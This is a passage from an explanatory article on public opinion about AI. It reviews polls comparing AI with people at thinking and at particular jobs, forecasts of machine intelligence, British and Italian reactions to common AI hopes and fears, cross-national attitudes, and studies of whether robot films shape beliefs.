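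The results for politicians mainly reflect partisanship. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rate AI as smarter than Trump and Vance, while Republicans were more likely to rate it as smarter than Biden and Harris. Partisanship also explains why AI had a bigger lead over both the average Democrat and the average Republican than over the average person, because members of each party marked the other side down more than they marked their own side up. These figures are therefore poor estimates of how intelligent Americans think AI is.

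YouGov also asked respondents to compare AI with themselves, much as the MIT researchers had asked children to do in the monster game. More respondents chose AI as the better thinker than chose themselves.

Answers also depended on the kind of thinking involved. On questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% said better and 28% said worse, and on creativity, 25% said better and 37% said worse. Frequent users rated AI higher than other people did on all three. They may have seen more of what it can do, or people who already admired it may use it more.

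People can consider AI good with facts and still not trust it to be accurate. In the spring 2026 poll, 47% of Americans trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 45% trusted it little or not at all. The Scottish children who called Alexa smart but did not think it was always correct had made the same distinction.

### Comparing AI with people job by job

Questions about specific tasks are easier to answer and check than questions about intelligence. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI did particular tasks better or worse than people. In both years, Americans on balance rated AI below people on every task.

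Over three years, the share who said AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift went to "about as well as people" rather than "better". Helping students with homework was the only task on which the "better" share grew, from 26% to 29%. Opinion of AI's hiring recommendations hardly changed. People had noticed some improvement in AI but had not changed how they ranked it against people.

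YouGov's spring 2026 poll held AI to a higher standard by comparing it with people who do a job professionally. Each respondent made this comparison for 15 of the 22 listed jobs, then predicted how AI would compare a decade later. The table shows half of the jobs and combines "much better" with "somewhat better" and "much worse" with "somewhat worse."

| Job | Better now | Worse now | Better in ten years | Worse in ten years |
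|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Creating software | 34% | 24% | 37% | 23% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 22% | 40% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 39% | 28% | 33% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 38% | 31% | 34% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 54% | 22% | 41% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 48% | 21% | 44% |
| Writing novels | 13% | 51% | 17% | 45% |
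| Conducting therapy | 10% | 55% | 14% | 50% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 58% | 13% | 56% |
| Writing stand-up comedy | 8% | 55% | 10% | 49% |

The order resembles what Langer and colleagues found in 2021. Americans still assign AI the jobs that sound like calculation and reserve for humans those that involve feeling, taste or conscience.

Respondents expected little change between 2026 and 2036. When they compared AI with professionals, "better" outnumbered "worse" at four of the 22 jobs for 2026 and at five for 2036. The added job was predicting stock-market trends. The share who thought AI would be better at scientific research was only two points higher for 2036 than for 2026. For translation, it was two points lower, which is probably chance.

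This is hard to reconcile with the 54% of the same sample who said AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to be. "Eventually" may mean after 2036, and a person may expect AI to become more intelligent than people without expecting it to make good jokes. Respondents may also have based their answer to the general question on a familiar story about the future, and their answers about jobs on what they had seen AI do lately. That would explain why the general forecast is dramatic while the specific ones show almost no change.

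### Forecasts from 2018, and how beliefs compare with the machines

Zhang and Dafoe also asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was to exist by certain years. The median respondent in 2018 gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. To compare these answers with an earlier survey of AI researchers, Zhang and Dafoe fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities and averaged the curves. The public's combined forecast reached 50% in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

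Some of that 35-year gap came from differing definitions. The researchers had forecast when machines would be better than all humans at all tasks, while the public had forecast when they would be better than the median human at almost all tasks. GovAI doubts that this explains the whole difference. In a 2017 pilot that asked about computer systems as capable as an average human, Americans again gave early dates, with a median probability of 44% by 2027. Respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were only a little more cautious, at 50% by 2028.

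In December 2026, the public's forecast looks much better than it did when Zhang and Dafoe published it. The leading models outperform the median human at a large part of the work people do on a computer. They don't yet meet the definition, because "almost all" economically relevant tasks include cleaning hotel rooms, rewiring houses and lifting patients, and robots are still far worse than people at most of those. 2028 is still just over a year away, and on current evidence a forecast of 2061 was much too late for the mental tasks in the definition.

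This does not show that the public understood AI better than the researchers, because many people may have guessed and happened to be close. Someone with no idea when something will happen may well say "about 50%" for the first date and give higher percentages for later ones, and 54%, 70% and 88% look a lot like that. The researchers had reasons for their dates, but those reasons turned out to be wrong.

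The later polls took place at different stages of AI's development. When YouGov started asking its robot question in January 2021, programs had beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but no machine could do the range of mental work that an ordinary office worker does. Anyone who said then that most robots were already more intelligent than humans was wrong. By March 2024, when 14% said AI was more intelligent than people, chatbots could recall more facts than any person but often failed at tasks with many steps. Their answer was correct for general knowledge but premature for intelligence in general.

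In October 2025, 61% of respondents said it was likely that machines would never surpass human intelligence, a prediction that has held up less well. That summer, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved enough problems for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Since then, AI has settled mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. This doesn't refute the prediction, since surpassing humans at mathematics isn't surpassing them at everything, but the prediction now depends on the remaining abilities, which are fewer each year.

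Respondents rated AI too low at some jobs and reasonably at others. By the spring of 2026, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, yet 54% said AI drove worse than professionals. Many of them had probably never ridden in one, and may have been thinking of the driver-assistance features in ordinary cars. The 24% who thought AI was worse than professionals at creating software were out of date or soon would be, as the leading models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. There is no agreed way to score novels, therapy or comedy, so the public's ratings of AI in those areas can't be shown to be wrong.

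The July 2026 answer that is hardest to defend is that AI thinks worse than the average person, which 29% of respondents chose. By then, the best models were far ahead of the average person on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and written reasoning, though they still failed at some things that most people find easy. The answer is easier to defend if those respondents meant that a machine's output does not count as thinking, however good it is. No test score would change the mind of someone who believes that, and YouGov did not ask whether respondents believed it.

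## How adults react to eight common stories about AI

Cave and colleagues asked British adults about the eight AI narratives that Cave and Dihal had identified, four hopes and four fears. For each narrative, they asked separately whether people had heard it, whether they expected it to come true, and whether it worried or excited them. Polls on whether AI will surpass or destroy humanity don't show whether respondents had already heard the idea, and they often don't cover how people feel about it.

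The 1,078 respondents belonged to an online panel that the market research agency GfK manages for the BBC, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. The 15% who had not heard of AI, or weren't sure, skipped the remaining questions, which left about 916 people. They described AI in their own words, read a short definition and then saw the eight stories in random order. Each story was one sentence about what AI "might" do, and was not labelled as a hope or a fear. The sentence for dominance, for example, was "AI might help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons".

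Respondents rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as concern and scores of 8 to 10 as excitement.

| Story | What AI might do | Had heard it | Likely | Unlikely | Concerned | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Make us over-reliant and replace humans in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 35% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Ease | Make daily life easier by doing more tasks | 53% | 48% | 5% | 13% | 29% |
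| Uprising | Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 30% | 16% | 45% | 7% |
| Dominance | Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 42% | 7% | 34% | 17% |
| Alienation | Please us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 18% | 25% | 51% | 8% |
| Immortality | Improve medicine so much that we could live forever | 19% | 19% | 28% | 21% | 25% |
| Gratification | Become the perfect friend | 16% | 18% | 26% | 30% | 11% |
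| Inhumanity | Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 12% | 30% | 38% | 8% |

### Known, believed and feared

Obsolescence was the best-known story, though its two-point lead over ease could be due to chance. It tied with alienation as the most feared. It ranked third for likelihood, behind the stories that AI will make life easier and that it will strengthen the military.

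The uprising story ranked third for familiarity and concern, and fourth for likelihood. Since 45% were concerned about an uprising and 30% thought it likely, at least 15% were concerned without thinking it likely. Only about one in five expected an uprising to affect them personally in their lifetime, and this hardly varied with age.

The four best-known stories were also the four that most people expected to come true. Across all eight, familiarity correlated strongly with perceived likelihood (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but hardly at all with concern (0.03). Ease was almost as well known as obsolescence but worried few people, while alienation worried half of the respondents, although only a fifth had heard of it.

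Eight stories are too few to support a general rule, and either familiarity or belief could be causing the other. Hearing a story may make it seem more likely, but journalists also write more about things that are already happening. Some respondents evidently believed a story without needing to hear it, since at least 12% thought smarter weapons were likely but didn't remember coming across the idea, which is easy to think of on one's own.

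More people thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising likely to come true than unlikely. Cave and colleagues write that "most respondents" thought them likely, but the share was below 50% for each of the four.

The tie between obsolescence and alienation is also less informative than it looks. Cave and colleagues meant obsolescence to be about work, but they mistakenly included relationships and socialising in the sentence describing it. Respondents who feared that people would talk only to machines could have expressed that fear under both stories, so the 51% for obsolescence can't be read as the share who feared for their jobs.

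Two of the supposed hopes, smarter weapons and the perfect friend, worried more people than they excited. Many people may simply not want more powerful weapons, whoever owns them. The reaction to the perfect friend is more surprising, because the sentence respondents read described a friend who would always listen and mentioned no drawback. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the bad side of this hope themselves, which would support Cave and Dihal's idea that each hope comes with a matching fear.

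The single scale from concern to excitement cannot show mixed feelings, because someone who is both very concerned and very excited has to choose a number in the middle. For the "ease" story, 58% of respondents were neither clearly concerned nor clearly excited, but some of them may have felt both strongly. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common worldwide, and that the same people often feel both.

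### What respondents thought AI was, and who controls it

Of the 622 people who described AI, 42% wrote about computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Those who mentioned robots made up only 14% of the full sample, and they may have known that other kinds of AI exist. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* therefore overstates the result when it cites the 25% as showing that a quarter of the British population confuses AI with robots.

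About 8% expressed anxiety even though they had only been asked to describe AI, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". Fourteen mentioned fiction, including six who named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, whose title contains the term they were describing, and two who named *The Terminator*. Films were therefore not what most people thought of first, though they may still have shaped people's ideas.

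Men were more likely than women to have heard the uprising story (48% versus 39%), and so were people in higher-income, better-educated households (47% versus 39% of the rest). The second difference surprised Cave and colleagues because British tabloids often illustrate AI news with pictures of the Terminator. Apparently, people can see these pictures many times without remembering a story about computers overpowering humans.

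Most respondents (62%) disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. About 30% said nobody asked for or wanted their views, and a similar share said they lacked the technical knowledge. Others thought the technology would advance whatever anyone did. One wrote, "that shit's out of the bottle now". Many older people felt they were too old to have any influence, and one asked, "Who is going to listen to an 80 year old?"

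This sense of powerlessness was unrelated to which stories people had heard, so the uprising story is not an obvious cause of it. It was also accurate for most individuals, since the question was about what "I" can influence. Someone who believes that voters or customers can shape AI together could still truthfully say that they can't do it alone.

### The same stories in Bologna

Sartori and Bocca (2022) report a close repeat in *Minding the gap(s)*. They emailed a survey to everyone at the University of Bologna, and 5,391 students and staff completed it before ChatGPT existed. They reworded the eight stories and asked whether each was likely within 15 years. More than three-quarters of the respondents were under 30, so they don't represent Italians as a whole.

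The Bologna figures below combine the published results for women and men.

| Story | UK: concerned | Bologna: concerned | UK: likely | Bologna: likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | 51% | 94% | 18% | 66% |
| Obsolescence | 51% | 88% | 35% | 60% |
| Uprising | 45% | 86% | 30% | 24% |
| Inhumanity | 38% | 82% | 12% | 47% |
| Dominance | 34% | 79% | 42% | 63% |
| Gratification | 30% | 54% | 18% | 67% |
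| Immortality | 21% | 71% | 19% | 5% |
| Ease | 13% | 23% | 48% | 66% |

Respondents in Bologna were not necessarily more frightened than those in Britain, because the two studies grouped answers differently. Sartori and Bocca divided people into the concerned and the excited, while Cave and colleagues left those in the middle of the scale out of both groups. Ranking the stories by concern gives a fairer comparison, and the two rankings are the same except that gratification and immortality swap positions.

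The two groups agreed much less about what would happen. AI friends and alienation were among the most expected stories in Bologna but among the least expected in Britain. The wording may partly explain this, since the British sentence described a "perfect" friend ready to meet "our every desire", while the Italian one described a friend who listens when needed and fulfils our desires. People now confide in chatbots at any hour, so the Bologna respondents were at least partly right, well within their 15 years.

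Among the four fears, uprising has the widest gap between concern and belief, with 86% of respondents concerned about it and 24% expecting it. Sartori and Bocca write that three in ten considered it plausible, but their own figures, 29% of women and 18% of men, work out to about a quarter overall. Respondents with a degree in computing were less likely to expect an uprising than those with no training in the field (19% against 27%), but nearly as likely to be concerned about one (83% against 88%).

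### Since chatbots became common

Fear of AI in Britain is older than ChatGPT. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) describes a British Science Association survey in which 36% believed that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Later British surveys mostly cover AI in general, so they can't show whether any of the eight stories has become more believable, but they do show that use of AI and unease about it have grown together. According to the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a third of the public used chatbots at least once a month, but a growing share thought AI would do society more harm than good, and "scary" was still a common word for it. In the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity.

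American figures show more clearly when opinion shifted. Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The Living Library's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reprints the yearly results. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

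The timing of the jump fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but that doesn't prove ChatGPT caused it. More surprisingly, overall concern barely moved over the next three years, even though AI became far more capable. Some specific worries did grow. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

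Those levels depend on which answers a survey offers. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent American surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is available, as 37% did in Pew's survey. But negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

The eight stories may also leave out what worries people most. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), an American survey of more than 1,200 people, respondents rated their concerns from 1 to 7. Robots becoming sentient, which is how a robot uprising usually begins in stories, averaged 4.42, and a threat to jobs averaged 4.56. Respondents were more concerned about AI influencing elections (5.34) and AI tricking people into giving up information (5.26), neither of which is among Cave and Dihal's hopes and fears. In both cases, the danger may come from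 a person using AI rather than from AI rebelling.

### Concern outside Britain

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports how adults in 25 countries answered Pew's question. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited and 42% felt both equally. The share who were mainly concerned was 39% in Britain and ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. No country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited.

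Surveys can find more positive views of AI when they ask a different question. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported in September that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries polled by Gallup, although worry was high in Western ones. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert et al., 2026) described a gloomier Pew survey, also of 37 countries, five days before Gallup's results came out. Both surveys can be right, since a person may enjoy using AI and still expect it to put people out of work.

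A country's ranking can also change from one survey to another. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) covers members of Generation Z, people born since about the late 1990s, in 33 markets. In India, 40% of them called the dangers of AI "very serious", the same share as in the United States. Yet in Pew's survey, which covered adults of all ages, only 19% of Indians were mainly concerned. Italy had one of the lowest figures in GlobeScan's survey and one of the highest in Pew's. Age and sampling may explain some of this, but a ranking from one survey is clearly not a reliable guide to a nation's feelings about AI.

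### Does Japan love robots because of Astro Boy?

According to a popular claim, the Japanese love robots because they grew up with Astro Boy, while Westerners fear them because they grew up with *The Terminator*. *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) makes a scholarly version of this argument, contrasting Japan's good robot boy with Western tales of robots that go mad. In 2007, Japan's foreign ministry made Astro Boy an envoy for safe overseas travel, and one Japanese city has registered him as a citizen.

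The claim is true only if the Japanese are fonder of robots than Westerners are and the stories are the reason. The surveys below are relevant to the first condition. The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means a more negative attitude.

| Measure | Japan | China | US | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting with robots (2007) | 1.75 | 2.17 | 1.49 | 1.67 | 2.10 |
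| Robots' influence on society (2007) | 2.63 | 2.83 | 2.32 | 2.71 | 2.94 |
| Robots and emotions (2007) | 2.84 | 2.60 | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.49 |
| More concerned than excited about AI (2025) | 28% | not asked | 50% | 39% | 29% |
| More excited than concerned about AI (2025) | 16% | not asked | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Generation Z: dangers of AI "very serious" (2025) | 12% | 13% | 40% | 30% | 24% |

The 2007 figures come from *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), which surveyed 467 people in seven countries. Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. The Japanese were in the middle on both and had the most negative average on robots and emotions, though most of the differences on that measure could be due to chance. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese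 were "not as positive as stereotypically assumed". *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) had even found the Japanese significantly more concerned about what robots might do to society.

These studies are weaker evidence against the stereotype than their frequent citation suggests. About half of the people in the 2007 study came from online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, and the study included only 59 Americans and 44 Chinese participants. The published numbers also conflict. The Japanese average for interacting with robots is 1.75, but a separate table gives 3.23 for Japanese Aibo fans and 2.07 for the other Japanese participants, and the overall average can't be lower than both group averages.

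The larger surveys of 2025 do show less worry in Japan than in the United States or Britain, but only 16% of the Japanese were mainly excited about AI, three points more than in Britain. Another 55% were equally excited and concerned. The questions were about AI, whereas Astro Boy is supposed to have made the Japanese fond of robots.

Some evidence about robots does support the claim. In *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), non-experts in Britain and Japan operated robots by remote control. The Japanese participants trusted robots more and, in particular, were less bothered by the idea of robots making judgments. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed surveys of about 42,000 adults in 29 countries and found people in Japan and South Korea consistently more comfortable with driverless cars and robot surgery. But *Perceptions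 of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study in which Japanese respondents opposed using AI to bring up children or care for people.

The evidence is weaker for the second part of the claim, that stories are the reason. Germans have had the same Hollywood robots as Americans, yet they answered Pew's question almost exactly as the Japanese did. In GlobeScan's survey, young Italians (13%) were as unworried as young Chinese people, and the Dutch (16%) were nearly as unworried. *The Terminator* was also already 23 years old when Bartneck and colleagues found Americans the least negative of seven nationalities, so the film alone can't explain why Americans were among the most worried in 2025.

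Researchers have offered other explanations, but they have used greater exposure to robots to explain both more worry and less. Bartneck and colleagues suggested in 2005 that the Japanese worried more because they had more contact with robots and knew their limits. *Breaking Down the Barriers* suggests that the Japanese trust robots more because they have lived with them for longer, and adds manga as a possible cause. Bartneck and colleagues also mention religion, on the theory that Buddhism holds that objects can have a spirit while Christianity separates things with souls from things without. None of these studies measured how many robot stories their participants had read or watched.

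Nationality is a poor predictor of what any one person thinks about AI. Bautista and colleagues calculated that differences between countries accounted for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robot surgery. The rest was among people in the same country, who had mostly grown up with stories about the same famous robots.

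## Whether films and games change what people believe about AI

If stories shape attitudes to AI, the attitudes of people in the same country should differ partly according to what they have watched, read or played. The usual claim is that stories of robot revolt make people expect or fear one. To test this, researchers would need to know what someone who has seen *The Terminator* would believe if they hadn't.

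Expecting and fearing also need separate tests, because a film might make an uprising more frightening without making it seem any more probable.

Fiction can plausibly change what people believe about AI. Naneva (2021), in *Attitudes toward robots*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sheffield, points to research suggesting that people take some of their expectations of resuscitation from fiction. Robots are a similar case, because most people have seen more of them on screen than in life. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments in which people read short stories and then used facts from them, including false ones, to answer general-knowledge questions. They did this less when the story took place in a fantastic world. Readers apparently keep science fiction partly separate from their beliefs about the real world.

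### Other explanations for a link

Suppose a survey found that people who watch films about robot revolts are more afraid of AI. The films might have frightened them, but there are other possible explanations:

- Fearful people may choose such films.
- Age or an interest in technology may affect both what people watch and what they believe.
- Films may only supply the words. Someone who distrusts AI because of a bad experience with an automated benefits system may still say "Skynet", because everyone understands it.

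These explanations can all be partly true, and they can also hide a real effect. If technology enthusiasts watch many robot films and are already relaxed about robots, the films could frighten them a little and still leave them calmer than other people.

Almost everyone also knows the story. People who have never watched *The Terminator* have seen images from it in the news and heard jokes about it. A survey can compare people who have seen many robot films with people who have seen few, but this may miss most of the effect, just as comparing people who smoke 20 cigarettes a day with people who smoke 25 would understate the harm of smoking.

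### People who have seen more robot films

The surveys of film viewing mostly point against the claim. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) questioned 287 people about 12 films with robots as main characters. They recruited 132 at a London screening of *Blade Runner*, where the audience came in costume and explored a warehouse full of sets and actors before the film. The other 155 answered online.

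Participants marked which of the films they had seen and completed a short version of the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale. It adds up people's reactions to statements about topics such as talking to robots, working with them and depending on them. People who had seen more robot films tended to have less negative attitudes toward robots. The correlation was −0.28, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

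Riek and colleagues also examined the films individually. None of the six they had classed as negative portrayals, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *I, Robot*, was significantly linked to attitudes. Three films with likeable robots, *WALL-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man*, were associated with slightly more positive attitudes, but each link accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

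Riek and colleagues suggest that seeing robots on screen may make people warm to them, as meeting people from an unfamiliar group sometimes does. They also acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction may already like technology, which seems especially likely for people who dress up to see *Blade Runner*. The study did not record when or how often people had seen a film, or whether they had watched all of it.

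Sundar, Waddell and Jung (2016), in *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome*, found a similar pattern among 379 older adults, whose average age was 66. Those who recalled more film robots were less anxious about robots. According to Science 2.0's *Hooray for Ex Machina*, this seemed to hold even when the robots they recalled were threatening, like the one in *The Terminator*.

Participants could list up to three films. Mental Floss' *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* reports that 160 people named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. These numbers add up to 379, so every participant named at least one robot film, and the study could not compare viewers with non-viewers. The count also depends on memory, since a person who likes robots may remember more robot films without having seen more than anyone else.

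Naneva asked 136 people how often they had come across robots in fiction over the past year. Those who had done so more often were slightly less negative about the social influence of robots and about emotions in interactions with them (correlations of −0.24 and −0.23). They also tended to have seen more news and documentaries about real robots (a correlation of 0.60), so it is hard to tell whether the fiction, the factual coverage or a general interest in robots explains their attitudes.

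These studies agree on the direction, which counts against the idea that robot films leave their regular viewers much more frightened of robots. They don't rule out a small frightening effect that viewers' interest in technology outweighs. They also provide little evidence about expectations of a takeover, since a person can be happy to talk to a robot and still think robots will one day seize power.

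### People who find screen AI realistic

The number of films people have seen may affect their beliefs about AI less than whether they believe those films. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* with a survey of 1,222 Americans in spring 2020. They first held focus groups where they showed students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin clips from *Terminator 2* and other films, and asked whether worrying about a machine apocalypse was justified.

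Only one focus-group participant called such scenarios realistic, and that person thought they would look nothing like the films. The participant expected an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another to "accidentally turn the world into ash" while trying to optimise a product. Another participant thought a person would have to use AI to cause the catastrophe. Both had evidently picked up ideas about disaster from outside the clips.

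In the survey, 228 people (19%) ticked "take over the world" on a list of things AI can do. Those who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to tick it than those who did not. This is fairly direct evidence against the claim that films and games change what people believe about AI, but it relies on people knowing where their ideas come from, and some may have forgotten a film about robot uprisings that they saw as children.

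Nader and colleagues reported a link between people's beliefs about AI and whether they thought entertainment media showed it realistically. They describe this as evidence that entertainment can affect beliefs. The table compares people who thought the portrayals were realistic with those who did not.

| Belief | Screen AI is realistic | Screen AI is not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) |
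| AI can replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) |
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) |

The last two rows leave out people who took neither side. The biggest gap is for relationships. The gap for takeover is only five percentage points, and the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

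The abstract gives the threshold for significance as "p < 0.5", clearly a misprint for the 0.05 in the methods section. A p value is the probability of getting a gap at least as big as the one observed if there were no real link. For the takeover question, Nader and colleagues report a p value of 0.005, but a standard test on the counts in the table gives about 0.19, well above the 0.05 threshold.

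They may have included the other 592 respondents, who took no side on realism. Only 87 of these (15%) ticked "take over the world", and a test with all three groups does give a significant result. But the undecided respondents also ticked jobs and surveillance less often than either of the other groups. They may have been less willing to tick any box, in which case the result would not show an effect of films.

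Among people who found screen AI realistic, more than twice as many ticked jobs as ticked takeover. The abstract is also easy to misread here, because it states that they were more likely to see AI as an emotional partner or apocalyptic robot "than to imagine AIs taking over jobs". They were relatively less inclined to tick jobs only in comparison with people who found screen AI unrealistic.

Even a solid link would not show whether films shape people's beliefs about AI or the other way around. Someone who already expects machines to take over has reason to call *The Terminator* realistic. The people who found such films realistic were also the most optimistic about AI, which would be surprising if believing films mainly made people afraid.

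### Reminding people of killer robots

Experiments avoid some of these problems. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran an experiment for their 2018 study of science fiction and autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents complain that the phrase exploits people's memories of films.

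On the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter describe asking a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that they would have films in mind, and half answered afterwards. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made a difference.

Across the whole sample, neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect. Carpenter had found in an earlier survey that calling the movement the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not change support for a ban either.

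People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong but don't give its size in Good Authority. They measured it within a single survey, so it may have lasted only minutes.

The experiment randomized the order of the questions but not people's film viewing. It can therefore show that a reminder affected keen viewers, but not that years of watching films made them oppose the weapons. Keen viewers may have read more about military technology, or the film questions may have prompted them to answer as science-fiction fans.

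This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the friendlier attitudes that Riek and colleagues found among people who had seen many robot films, because a person can want a robot in the kitchen and still object to robots that decide whom to shoot.

When Young and Carpenter let people explain their views, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. This suggests that most opponents did not even take their wording from films, although people do not always know where their fears come from.

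### The same robots, labelled as fact or fiction

Naneva showed all participants the same six-minute video of real robots shopping for and helping elderly people. Before they watched, Naneva randomly assigned them to read that it came from either a documentary for a robotics conference or a short fiction film for a science-fiction festival.

People who read that the video was fiction were more negative about its robots afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, their attitude to using these robots averaged 3.24, compared with 3.79 in the documentary group. They also scored higher on negative attitudes towards interacting with robots in general (16.8 against 14.5, on a scale from 6 to 30) and towards emotions in dealings with robots (16.4 against 14.3, on a scale from 5 to 25). The label accounted for between 6% and 9% of the variation on these measures, a moderate effect. It made no significant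 difference to how anxious people felt about the robots in the video.

This result is uncertain for several reasons. Naneva excluded 94 of the 230 people who completed the study, 70 of them for spending less than 18 seconds on the page with the label, a limit set after seeing how long people had taken. Many of those who remained did not believe the label. In the fiction group, 34 of 64 thought the robots were real, and in the documentary group, 38 of 72 thought the video was fiction. Everyone answered straight after the video and Naneva did not contact them again, so the study does not show whether the difference lasted until the next day.

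More importantly, the video didn't show a revolt. People can more easily agree that using a robot is a good idea if the robot exists, and that alone could explain much of the difference. Naneva also removed the statement that robots will dominate society, because it fitted poorly with the rest of the scale. The study therefore shows that a fiction label can make robots less appealing, but it doesn't test whether fiction makes people expect a takeover.

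In a smaller experiment with 56 people, Naneva showed half of them pictures of fictional robots such as C-3PO from *Star Wars* and the other half pictures of real ones such as Honda's Asimo. Attitudes did not differ significantly between the two groups until Naneva adjusted for how good or evil the robots seemed. After that adjustment, participants who had seen the fictional robots showed a stronger bias against robots, but only on a test of how quickly people associate robots with pleasant or unpleasant words.

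However, participants had rated the fictional robots as more good than the real ones. The adjustment therefore treats C-3PO as if he were no more lovable than Asimo, which removes part of the films' effect. Naneva concludes that the experiment did little to explain the effect of fiction.

### Experiments with whole stories

Two experiments that randomly assigned people to receive a robot story used friendly stories. In one, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015), 75 people met Telenoid, a robot with a humanlike face, after reading a short story about it, a factual leaflet or nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie and, according to OnFiction (2015), more appealing. They were meeting one odd-looking robot for the first time, so the effect may not apply to robots in general or last beyond that day.

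Appel and colleagues used a full-length film and checked whether its effects lasted. They showed 56 students, with an average age of 21, either *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief who befriends a care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Both are science fiction and about the same length, and the students found them equally absorbing, but only the first is about a robot.

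Students who had seen the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of what care robots could do. They scored one point higher than the other students on a five-point scale, and the gap was still 0.97 when they answered again about 16 days later. This is a big effect and the best evidence here that a single film can leave a lasting impression.

Students who had seen *Robot and Frank* kept an idea of what a care robot does, but not a greater wish to have one. They were only 0.16 points more willing to use one, and 0.12 points more willing two weeks later. Both differences could easily be due to chance, though the groups were so small that the study could have missed a real change of half a point.

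Appel and colleagues argue that the film did increase willingness indirectly, because students with a clearer idea of robots felt closer to them, and those who felt closer were more willing to use them. But only the film was randomly assigned, so the link between feeling closer to robots and being willing to use them is again correlational.

A film about an uprising might give people a vivid picture of one without strengthening their belief that it will happen. In the master's thesis *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, Dorfling (2020) found something like this among viewers of *I, Robot*, in which robots try to overthrow humanity, and *Chappie*, about a police robot that gains a mind. The films affected viewers' attitudes only for a short time afterwards. They had little effect on what viewers feared or expected, and viewers used them as "visual aids" for ideas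 about AI that they had got elsewhere.

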